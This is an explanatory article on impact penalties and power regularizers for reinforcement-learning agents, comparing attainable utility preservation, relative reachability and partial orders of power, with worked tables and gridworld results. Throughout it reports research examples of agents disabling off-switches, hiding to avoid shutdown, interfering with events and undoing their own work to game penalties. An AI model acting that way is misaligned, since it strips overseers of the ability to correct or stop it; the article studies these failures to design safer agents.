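# Using partial orderings of power in impact penalties and power regularizers for agents

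## What are impact penalties, power regularizers and partial orders of power?

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward when the agent changes what can be achieved or reached, compared with a baseline such as the agent doing nothing. A power regularizer is a term in the agent's objective that discourages or manages power, either the agent's own or another party's. Both exist because people struggle to write down everything they care about, and an agent that competently pursues an incomplete instruction can do damage that nobody thought to rule out.

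An impact penalty or power regularizer needs a measure of ability, and ability has many dimensions. Suppose someone rearranges a workshop so that building chairs becomes easier and painting them becomes harder. We can't say whether the owner can now do more or less overall without deciding how much building matters compared with painting. A partial order of power ranks one situation above another only when the first is at least as good for every goal under consideration and better for at least one, so it leaves cases like this unranked.

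### Rewards, policies and values

Most work on these penalties belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

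A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To score one, the designer adds up the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends (provided the discount factor γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

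The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect when it starts there and follows that policy. The Q-value attaches to a state and an action together: it is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. If the policy is the best one available for some goal g, the value of the state becomes its attainable value for g:

V*_g(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected return for g starting from s.

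"Goal" here means a reward function. For example, the goal of reaching a certain door might give a reward of 1 on arrival. If the door is 15 steps away, the attainable value is 0.86. It falls to 0.84 if someone leaves a crate in the corridor that adds a two-step detour, and to 0 if someone bricks up the only doorway. Attainable value is what the agent could get if it tried, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent heads for the door.

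### Why penalize a change in ability?

Reward functions go wrong in odd ways. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions a video-game agent that died on purpose before entering a level where points were harder to score at first. The more general problem is that a reward function covering only one aspect of the world gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may do a lot of damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task.

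Designers can try to prevent side effects by listing the things an agent must not disturb and attaching a penalty to each. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) accept that this can work for an agent confined to a few narrow environments, but they doubt that it scales, because each new environment demands more human effort. An agent that carries a box across a room should not break vases on the way, and an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete other files, but nobody can write out every rule of this kind.

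Turner and his co-authors treat writing a reward function as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. Correction helps only if the right goal is still achievable by then. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because its owners can send it to the right one. But if it smashes an expensive machine on the way, a new reward function can't undo the damage.

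So the agent should keep its ability to pursue the correct goal, which neither it nor the designers can yet state. Actions that change the agent's ability to pursue one goal tend to change its ability to pursue others. The smashed machine could have made many kinds of widget, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The designers can therefore pick a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the task, used only to measure what the agent could achieve, and penalize changes in their attainable values. Turner and colleagues do not require the correct goal to be in the set.

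Measuring impact with a small sample of auxiliary goals relies on the assumption that most things are useful for several goals. If every goal had its own separate tool, losing one tool would change the attainable value for only one goal, and a small sample would probably miss it. The assumption looks more plausible in factories and kitchens, where most things have several uses.

Why a penalty, and not a plain prohibition on lasting change? Krakovna and colleagues answer with an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking an egg are both irreversible, but the agent can walk around the vase at a small cost in time, and it cannot make an omelette with whole eggs. A ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty lets a large task reward pay for a change that the task really needs:

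objective = task reward − λ × measured impact.

The penalty strength, λ, sets how heavily measured impact counts against task reward. The best-known impact measures are relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach, and attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in how well the agent can achieve auxiliary goals.

### Compared with what?

Measuring a change means comparing two situations, one of which is the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for impact, not as a standard of good performance. If the baseline is doing nothing, for example, it may be a terrible way to do the job.

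One candidate for the baseline is the agent's starting state. But the world changes by itself, and the agent can lower its measured impact by preventing those changes. Krakovna's team built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state can't be restored. With this baseline, agents under two of the three impact measures the team tested learned to take the dish off the belt, although this didn't get them to their own goal any faster.

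The designer can instead compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. That removes the motive for interfering with the customer's meal, but it can give the agent a motive to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent's best plan may be to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

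The stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, so the rescue counts only once and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. But it can miss side effects. In an example from Krakovna's team, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no impact, because the crash in the baseline would spill it too.

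### Side effects and power

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, treats limiting side effects and limiting power as two separate technical problems. They are easy to confuse because attainable values can measure both. Turner's example of a side effect is an agent that crosses a room and kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalize that. The agent makes a mess but gains nothing by it. Turner also asks when agents will tend to seek power, and argues that a great many different goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. He claims to have a method for reducing an agent's impact, but not one that reliably keeps agents from seeking power.

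Side effects typically reduce an agent's ability to achieve goals, while the usual worry about power is that the agent gains ability. Suppose the designers are about to switch a robot off to correct it, and it hides without breaking anything. Compared with doing nothing, which would have ended in shutdown, hiding increases the value the robot can attain for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply here, so Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well. They argue that preserving the agent's ability to pursue the right goal is not enough, because the designers must also remain able to give it that goal.

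A power regularizer also has to specify whose power it covers. Attainable value, as defined above, is what the agent could get, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. The agent's options and other people's often change together, as when a machine breaks. But a robot that keeps the only key to a storeroom shuts everyone else out without losing any options itself.

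### Ranking without a single scale

A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Formally, it is a relation "at least as high as" with three properties. Every item is at least as high as itself. If two items are each at least as high as the other, they are the same item. If x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. A total order, such as the usual order of the whole numbers, is a partial order that ranks every pair.

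For comparisons of power, the items are lists of attainable values with one entry per goal. State x dominates state y if V*_g(x) ≥ V*_g(y) for every goal g in the set, with strict inequality for at least one. Two states are incomparable if x does better for some goal and y does better for another. (Two different states can also share exactly the same list, in which case they tie. Strictly speaking, the partial order is on the lists and not on the states.)

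Dominance is appealing because it assumes little. It doesn't require anyone to decide which goals matter more or to put the goals on a common scale. Multiplying a reward function by ten makes all its values ten times as large without changing the best policy for it. This rescaling doesn't affect dominance, which compares each goal only with itself.

The drawback of a partial order is that it leaves some pairs of states unranked, and adding goals can only make it harder for one state to beat another on all of them. If x beats y on one goal and loses on another, the pair stays incomparable however many goals the designer adds. A single added goal can also make a pair incomparable when x previously dominated y.

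Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment, which uses information theory to measure an agent's control over future states as a single number, can stay the same when an action makes one state unreachable and opens up another. This might happen if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase. A partial order that compares the two situations goal by goal leaves them unranked rather than equal, because anyone who wanted sushi has lost something and anyone who wanted a vase has gained something.

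In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent must choose once among five options. Each option brings a task reward and leads to a state with its own attainable values for three auxiliary goals. Option N, doing nothing, is the baseline.

| Option | Task reward | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Relation to N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | baseline |
| A, modest gain | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | A dominates N |
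| B, trade | 12 | 9 | 3 | 5 | incomparable |
| C, loss | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | N dominates C |
| D, huge gain with a tiny loss | 100 | 50 | 4.9 | 5 | incomparable |

On task reward alone, the agent picks D, or B if D is unavailable. The order on abilities ranks the options differently. Option A raises the attainable value for goals 1 and 2 and leaves goal 3 unchanged, so A dominates N. Option C lowers the values for goals 1 and 2 and raises none, so N dominates C. Option B gains 4 on goal 1 and loses 2 on goal 2, so it is incomparable with N. Option D gains 45 on goal 1 and loses only 0.1 on goal 2, but that loss is enough to make it incomparable with N too.

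Dominance describes what the agent is able to do, not whether that is desirable. A designer worried about side effects will look first at C, where the agent can do less than before. A designer worried about the agent's power may be more concerned about A, and will surely be more concerned about D, where the attainable value for one goal has grown tenfold.

The table shows that "incomparable" does not mean "roughly equal". B is incomparable with N, and N with D. If incomparability were a kind of equality, B and D would be equal too. But D is higher than B on goal 1 (50 against 9) and goal 2 (4.9 against 3) and equal to it on goal 3, so D dominates B.

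This makes it awkward to build a penalty from the order, because the formula above needs a number to multiply by λ and subtract from the task reward. The order gives only a direction, up or down, for A and C, and no direction at all for B and D.

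## What does a goal-robust ordering of power say, and how often is it silent?

A ranking of power is robust to goals if it holds whichever goal the agent ends up with. A unanimous ordering ranks one state at least as high as another only if the comparison holds for every goal in a set. A majority ordering requires the comparison to hold only for most of those goals, so it can rank more pairs of states, but it lacks some useful properties of a partial order.

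### The unanimous ordering

Under the unanimous ordering, state x has at least as much power as state y if, for every goal in a set G, the value attainable from x is at least as high as the value attainable from y.

The simplest version compares the states that the agent can reach. State x has at least as much power as y if the agent can reach every state from x that it can reach from y. This is a special case of the unanimous ordering in which actions are deterministic, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and G contains one goal per state, worth 1 if the agent ever reaches that state and 0 otherwise. Each attainable value is then 1 if the goal's state is reachable and 0 if it isn't, so the two orderings are the same.

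With discounting, distance matters too. Two rooms in the same building may give access to the same places and still be incomparable, because one is nearer the kitchen and the other nearer the street.

Discounting causes a worse problem when goals reward the agent for being in particular states. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in state x, and another gives 1 for every step spent in state y. An agent in y starts receiving the y goal's reward immediately, while an agent in x has to get to y first, so the attainable value of the y goal is higher from y. Likewise, the attainable value of the x goal is higher from x. If G has a goal like this for every state, no two states are comparable, even if one is a control room and the other is a locked cupboard. One remedy is to count reward only from the next step, since the agent can no longer influence the reward for its present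 state.

### The majority ordering

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, leave out the present reward in this way and then take an average. They start from a probability distribution D over reward functions and define the power of state s as

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions R from D, of [V*_R(s) − R(s)].

The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the scale of a reward per step.

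Suppose state d is a dead end, where the agent stays forever, while from state x the agent can either stay put or move to a state y and stay there. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, the power of d is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of x is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

But this result depends on D. If D contains only the goal of being in the dead end d, then d has the greatest possible power. Turner and colleagues therefore permute D, reassigning the same rewards to different states in every possible way, and compare x and d under each version. They write that x has at least as much power as d for "most" distributions if, for every starting D, x has more power than d in at least as many versions as it has less.

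If the original goal pays 1 in a single state and nothing elsewhere, there are three versions:

| Rewarded state | Power of x | Power of d |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

So x wins by two to one, although the last row prevents the unanimous ordering from ranking x against d. x can't lose the vote whatever goal we start from, because whenever a set of rewards gives d more power than x, swapping the rewards of x and d gives x more power than d. Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for any state whose options include a relabelled copy of another state's options, provided the relabelling only swaps states in pairs.

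The vote gives each permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some of these goals than others, so even if x wins the vote, it may not give more power for the goals an agent will actually have.

Their measure also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning number. In one of their examples, a state with three outcomes formally gives more power than a state with two, but two of the three outcomes each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that explores at random will almost never find either, so in practice it has more options from the state with two outcomes.

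If x is at least as high as y for every goal, it is at least as high on any average of those goals, so averaging never contradicts a unanimous ranking. An average also ranks the pairs that unanimity leaves open. With equal weights on the three goals in the earlier example, option B averages about 5.7 and doing nothing averages 5, so B ranks higher. But B ranks below doing nothing if goal 2, on which it scores lower, has more than twice the weight of goal 1.

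### How often are two states comparable?

Suppose that moving from one state to another changes the attainable values of n goals, and that each value goes up or down independently with equal chance. The two states are comparable only if all n values go up or all n go down. Each of these has probability (1/2)ⁿ, so

P(comparable) = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

That is 1/4 for 3 goals, 1/512 for 10 goals and about 1/500,000 for 20. Goals whose values stay exactly the same don't count towards n. Such ties may be rare in practice, because an agent that estimates its attainable values will make small errors.

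Real goals are not independent. A power cut makes almost everything harder, and a new set of tools makes many jobs easier. Suppose each change has an overall direction, up or down, and each goal independently follows it with probability 0.9. For n goals, two states are then comparable with probability 0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ.

| Number of goals | Comparable if goals are independent | Comparable if each goal follows the overall direction 90% of the time |
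|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 50 | practically never | 0.5% |

Correlation between goals makes far more pairs comparable when there are ten goals, but most pairs remain incomparable when there are fifty. For half of all pairs to be comparable with fifty goals, each goal would have to follow the overall direction about 98.6% of the time.

The ordering guarantees nothing about goals outside G, so a designer who is unsure which goal is right has a reason to add more. Each added goal makes the remaining rankings more trustworthy but may leave fewer of them. Fewer rankings are lost when the goals are correlated, but if fifty goals are correlated enough to rank most pairs, a handful of them would usually have produced the same rankings.

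### Majorities can cycle

Requiring agreement from a majority of goals ranks more pairs than requiring agreement from all of them (a rule could also ask for any number k out of n). But majority comparisons can go round in a circle. Take three states with these attainable values:

| State | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P beats Q on goals 1 and 3, Q beats R on goals 1 and 2, and R beats P on goals 2 and 3. Each state therefore beats one of the others by two goals to one and loses to the other, so none ranks first. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. The unanimous ordering leaves all three pairs unranked, and an equal-weight average gives every state a score of 2.

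Because of cycles, an agent that treats each majority comparison as an improvement can end up worse off for every goal. Starting from P, it moves to R, which beats P, and then to Q, which beats R. If there is a fourth state with values (2.9, 0.9, 1.9), the agent moves there next, because that state beats Q on goals 1 and 3. Each of the three moves improved a majority of goals, but the fourth state is worse than P for all of them.

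Transitivity needs a separate check for the permutation-based ordering, because that ordering counts permuted distributions, not goals in a fixed list. Turner and colleagues don't include a proof of transitivity among their listed results, and they warn in a footnote that their inequalities hold pair by pair. Most permutations may give state v more power than u, and most may give w more power than v, but these may be different permutations, so it need not be true that most satisfy both inequalities.

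Their definition applies to any two functions of a distribution, not only to the power of states, and the ordering can cycle when applied that generally. For example, P, Q and R can be three functions whose values under the three versions of a goal that rewards a single state are given by the three columns, and which equal one another everywhere else.

Cycles are much harder to produce for the power of actual states. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall reward distribution unchanged, so the majority vote has only one distribution to count. Turner and colleagues prove that the majority ordering must then agree with a numerical comparison of the states' power under that distribution. Such comparisons can't cycle unless the numbers are equal, so three states could form a majority cycle only if they had exactly the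 same power under every such distribution for which the measure is defined.

In his thesis, Turner makes the stronger conjecture that one state has at least as much power as another for most distributions if and only if it has at least as much under every continuous, bounded distribution in which the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed. If this is true, the majority ordering of states is transitive, because the second condition is transitive. He also conjectures that the ordering is incomplete. If so, even a majority rule would leave some pairs of states unranked.

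### Comparing policies

Two policies can still be incomparable after a designer settles on one distribution of goals. At a single state, the average-value measure ranks all the actions by how much power the agent can expect to have after each. But a policy chooses an action at every state, and Turner counts one policy as at least as power-seeking as another only if its action seeks at least as much power at every state. He finds that many pairs of policies are incomparable under this definition.

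His example is a policy that seeks as much power as possible at one state and as little as possible at the next, much as someone earns money in order to spend it. This policy is neither more nor less power-seeking than one that does the opposite at both states. The earlier calculation applies here with states in place of goals. If two policies differ at ten states, and each is equally likely to be the one that seeks more power at any given state, independently of the other states, the probability that they are comparable is 1 in 512.

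At least one policy always seeks as much power as possible at every state, so the ordering has a top. But the order of two actions can change with the discount factor γ. When γ is near 0, power depends mostly on how many states the agent can reach in the next step, and when γ is near 1, it depends on where the agent can eventually settle. An ordering required to hold for every discount factor as well as every goal would rank even fewer pairs of actions.

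### Ranking opportunities in economics

Economists met much the same problem when they tried to measure a person's freedom. They compare opportunity sets, or menus, of the options open to someone. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) surveys the main approaches. If a person has a single known preference, a menu is worth as much as its best option. This gives a complete ranking of menus, but the other options add nothing. Foster traces one reason for valuing those options, uncertainty about future preferences, to David Kreps's 1979 work on flexibility. For example, a graduate who doesn't yet know whether she will prefer teaching or engineering can gain from keeping both open.

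Foster's own proposal, effective freedom, is the unanimous ordering with preferences in place of goals. Menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if, for each preference the person might turn out to have, A contains something at least as good as everything in B. If only one preference is possible, this ranks every pair of menus, but if any preference is possible, it ranks A at least as high as B only when A contains every option in B.

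The ordering can rank menus even when the preferences are opposed. Foster imagines Kamala, who on some nights wants films with dancing and no fights, and on other nights wants fights and no dancing. From best to worst, she ranks four films w, x, y, z when she wants dancing and z, y, x, w when she wants fights. A menu of w and z beats a menu of x and y in both moods, because it contains her favourite film for each. Opposed goals therefore need not have opposed attainable values, since the agent can follow a different plan for each goal.

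This relies on Kamala knowing her mood before she picks a film. Amartya Sen proposed a stricter test for when a person must pick before knowing their preference. It requires one menu to contain a single option that is at least as good as everything in the other, whatever the preference turns out to be. Sen's test leaves the two menus unranked.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) avoided unranked menus by ignoring preferences. They assumed that all one-option menus offer equal freedom, that two options offer more than either alone, and that adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, never changes their ranking. They proved that the only reflexive and transitive ranking with these properties ranks menus by their number of options. Foster finds this result deeply arbitrary and shows that it depends mostly on the assumption about one-option menus, which implies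 that a menu with one dreadful job offers as much freedom as a menu with one excellent job.

Other economists combined quantity with quality. One ranking places a menu above another only if it has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good. For menus drawn from five strictly ranked options, Foster reports that this leaves only about 10% of pairs unranked. The figure would be 50% if the two criteria were independent and never tied. It is lower partly because of ties and partly because larger menus tend to contain better options.

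For menus that effective freedom can't rank, Foster offers a tie-breaker. He counts all the options, whether or not they are on the menu, for which the menu has something at least as good under every possible preference. The count never contradicts a ranking that effective freedom gives, but elsewhere it can hide disagreement between preferences. A menu with only w scores 1, because no other film ranks at or below w in both moods, and a menu with x and y scores 2. The count therefore ranks the menu with x and y higher, although w is the film Kamala most wants to see on a dancing night.

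Kenneth Arrow (1995) instead gave each preference a probability and a utility function, and valued a menu by the expected utility of its best option. This ranks every pair of menus, but someone must decide how likely each preference is and how to measure their utilities on a common scale. The average-value measure of power has the same form, with reward functions in place of utility functions and policies in place of menu options, so its ranking of states that the partial ordering leaves incomparable depends on the same two decisions.

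## How do impact penalties turn many abilities into one number?

An impact penalty needs a number for every change, including changes that the partial order can't rank. The usual solution is to measure the change in attainable value for each goal and add the results together. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write the general recipe as

impact = Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current state)).

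The sum is over goals x, with weights wₓ, and f converts a change in attainable value into an amount of impact. Gains and losses both count if f(d) = |d|, but only losses count if f(d) = max(d, 0).

### Adding gains and losses together

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, counts both gains and losses. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), which assumes that it does its best at goal i after taking action a. It then compares each action with a no-op, written ∅, which means doing nothing for one step. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues add up the absolute differences:

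PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

They then divide by a scaling term, multiply by the penalty strength λ and subtract the result from the task reward R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

SCALE(s) is usually the total attainable value after doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the fraction is the change relative to what the agent could have achieved anyway. The designer can instead set SCALE(s) to the penalty of some mild action.

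The scaling term gives λ a definite meaning in a simple case. If reaching the goal has a reward of 1 and ends the episode, nothing is attainable afterward, so PENALTY equals SCALE. The net reward for finishing is then 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 will never finish.

With SCALE set to 1, the five options from the earlier example have these penalties and net rewards:

| Option | Task reward | AUP penalty | Net reward, λ = 1 | Net reward, λ = 2.5 | Net reward, λ = 4 |
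|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, modest gain | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2.5 | −2 |
| B, trade | 12 | 6 | 6 | −3 | −12 |
| C, loss | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| D, huge gain with a tiny loss | 100 | 45.1 | 54.9 | −12.75 | −80.4 |

The agent picks D until λ reaches about 2.14, where 100 − 45.1λ equals 10 − 3λ. It then picks A until λ reaches about 3.33, where A's net reward falls to 0, and does nothing above that. It never picks B or C. Dividing by the usual SCALE, which is 15 here, would raise the two thresholds to about 32 and 50 without otherwise changing the choices.

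A designer who wants the agent to pick A has to set λ within a fairly narrow range. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent starts to do something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. That works in this example if the steps are small, but halving λ from 4 to 2 would take the agent straight from doing nothing to picking D.

AUP's penalty measures distance from the baseline, so it doesn't follow the power order. A dominates N and N dominates C, yet A and C both incur a penalty, and A's is larger. A's penalty would still be 3 if A lowered attainable value by 2 for goal 1 and by 1 for goal 2 instead of raising it by those amounts. An option that raised attainable value by 3 for goal 1 and lowered it by 3 for goal 2 would incur a penalty of 6, although its average attainable value would equal N's.

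Turner and colleagues deliberately count gains in ability because of cases like a robot that hides to avoid shutdown. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing all differences can also keep the agent from making changes that people want.

### Counting only losses

Relative reachability counts only losses, and its goals are the states themselves. The reachability of state y from state x is

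R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the whole set of states S:

impact = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0).

A simpler penalty would measure how hard it has become to return to the baseline state. But that measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases counts no more than breaking one. Krakovna's team tested this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. On either route, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Agents with the simpler penalty took the short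 route whichever baseline the team used, while agents with relative reachability or AUP took the longer one.

In the five-option example, a loss-only penalty is 0 for A, 2 for B and C, and 0.1 for D. The agent picks D until λ reaches 900 and A after that. It never chooses to do nothing, because A has no penalty. Without its small loss on goal 2, D would have no penalty either, and the agent would choose it however large λ was.

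Unlike AUP's penalty, a loss-only penalty never contradicts the power order. If x dominates y, x has lost no more than y on any goal, so its penalty can't be higher. As long as every weight is positive, the penalty is 0 exactly when the new state scores at least as high as the baseline on every goal. But the penalty also compares states that the order leaves unranked. For example, B and C are incomparable, but both have a penalty of 2 because B's gain of 4 on goal 1 doesn't count.

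Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, arrive at almost the same penalty by another route. Side effects matter, they argue, because we may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. So they give the agent a bonus for being able to complete a future task that it doesn't yet know:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × V*ᵢ(s).

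F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, V*ᵢ(s) is the value attainable on that task from state s, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely targets. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step.

This basic bonus rewards power. If the three goals in the example were equally likely future tasks, their attainable values would add up to 15 for N, 18 for A, 17 for B, 13 for C and 59.9 for D. The agent would then have a reason to pick D even without a task reward.

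In the full method, the agent earns credit for a future task only if a reference agent that had done nothing so far could also complete it. In deterministic environments, this caps the value of each future task at its baseline value. The totals become 15 for N, 15 for A, 13 for B, 13 for C and 14.9 for D, each equal to 15 minus the loss-only penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show that in these environments the capped bonus always creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

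### Choices that dominance doesn't settle

Each method relies on several choices that the designer can't read off a dominance relation:

| Choice | AUP | Relative reachability | Future tasks with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Any set of reward functions | Reaching each state | Reaching each state |
| Weights | Equal, in each goal's own units | Equal for every state | Probability of each task |
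| Direction | Gains and losses | Losses | Losses |
| Usual baseline | Doing nothing for this step | Doing nothing for this step | Doing nothing since the start |
| Strength in the main tests | Fixed at 0.67 | Best of eight values | Highest that still allows the task |

The units of each goal's reward function can change which action the agent picks. Multiplying the reward function for goal 2 by ten leaves dominance unchanged, but the AUP penalties become 12 for A, 24 for B, 11 for C and 46 for D. The agent now picks D until λ reaches about 2.17 and does nothing above that, so no penalty strength makes it pick A. The scaling term can't correct this, because it cancels only a factor common to all the goals.

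Relative reachability avoids this problem by giving every goal a reward of 1, but its results depend on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose an undiscounted model of a room has 100 positions for a crate and two conditions for a vase, intact and broken. Breaking the vase makes half the states unreachable, and wedging the crate makes 99% of them unreachable. If the model also distinguished 99 patterns of shards, breaking the vase would make 99% of states unreachable too. Krakovna's team acknowledged in 2018 that people often value some states much more than others, and suggested learning weights for states from human feedback.

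### Interference and delayed effects

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues formally defines the incentive to interfere, as when an agent takes the sushi off the belt. An agent has an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the auxiliary reward remains.

In an environment with two states, x₀ and x₁, doing nothing moves the agent from x₀ to x₁ permanently, but the agent can also act to stay in x₀. With the basic bonus, staying is better whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the next task requires x₀ or x₁. If γ = 0.99, the incentive to stay disappears only when x₁ is at least a hundred times as likely as x₀ to be the next target. This is because an agent that stays can still reach x₁ one step later, while an agent that leaves can never return to x₀.

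The capped bonus removes the incentive in deterministic environments, where Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. Random events make the baseline harder to choose. In their example, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone when they would knock it over, and avoid breaking the vase itself when they wouldn't. The baseline should therefore be what would have happened on that occasion, not an average. A simulator can replay the same random events with a different action, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

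The stepwise baseline also removes the interference incentive under this definition, since doing nothing always has a penalty of 0. But its penalty for delayed effects can be too small. Suppose an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If the agent does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, so its attainable value hardly changes. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling the switch at step 1 therefore has a penalty of just 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996.

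To fix this, they simulate several further steps of doing nothing, once after the action and once after the no-op, and compare the Q-values at the end of these "inaction rollouts". By then, the agent that did nothing has shut down.

Rollouts don't fix every case. In another example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing afterwards. From then on, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. A penalty on absolute changes would even penalize the agent for saving the vase.

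For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 comparing the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, although their 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise baseline. This comparison again gives the agent a reason to put a vase back on the belt after rescuing it. They propose to address this by designing the task reward so that the agent receives it for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue.

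### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues used five. In Options, the agent can wedge a crate into a corner on its way to the goal. In Damage, it can bump into a pacing human. In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off-switch. In Offset, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase and may then put the vase back on the belt. In Interference, it can stop a pallet that is on its way to a human.

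By default, the team used 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. An agent scored 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it did not observe the deduction. The agents could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, except for an ordinary learner with no penalty and a version of AUP without rollouts.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
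|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, baseline of inaction since the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

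The relative reachability agent counted only losses and used inaction since the start as its baseline. Each of those choices caused the same failure in a version of AUP, so the table doesn't show that reward functions work better than reachability. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and absolute differences.

They also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five random ones were enough. They take this as evidence that attainable values for different goals are correlated. The experiment supports this for very small worlds, where a wedged crate interferes with almost every goal.

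The off-switch results depend on the baseline as well as on whether gains count. Krakovna's team ran the same test in 2018. When the baseline was inaction since the start, agents with loss-only versions of relative reachability and AUP disabled the switch, while agents with absolute-difference versions left it alone, which agrees with the table. When the baseline was the starting state, all the agents left the switch alone, including those that counted only losses. The team suggests this is because disabling the switch is irreversible.

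Turner's starting-state agent disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Differences in tuning might explain why the two teams' results disagree. Krakovna's team tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty in each world. Turner's team kept λ at 0.67 for the comparison in the table. The teams also used different kinds of agent, so we can't tell from these results how a starting-state baseline affects whether an agent disables its off-switch.

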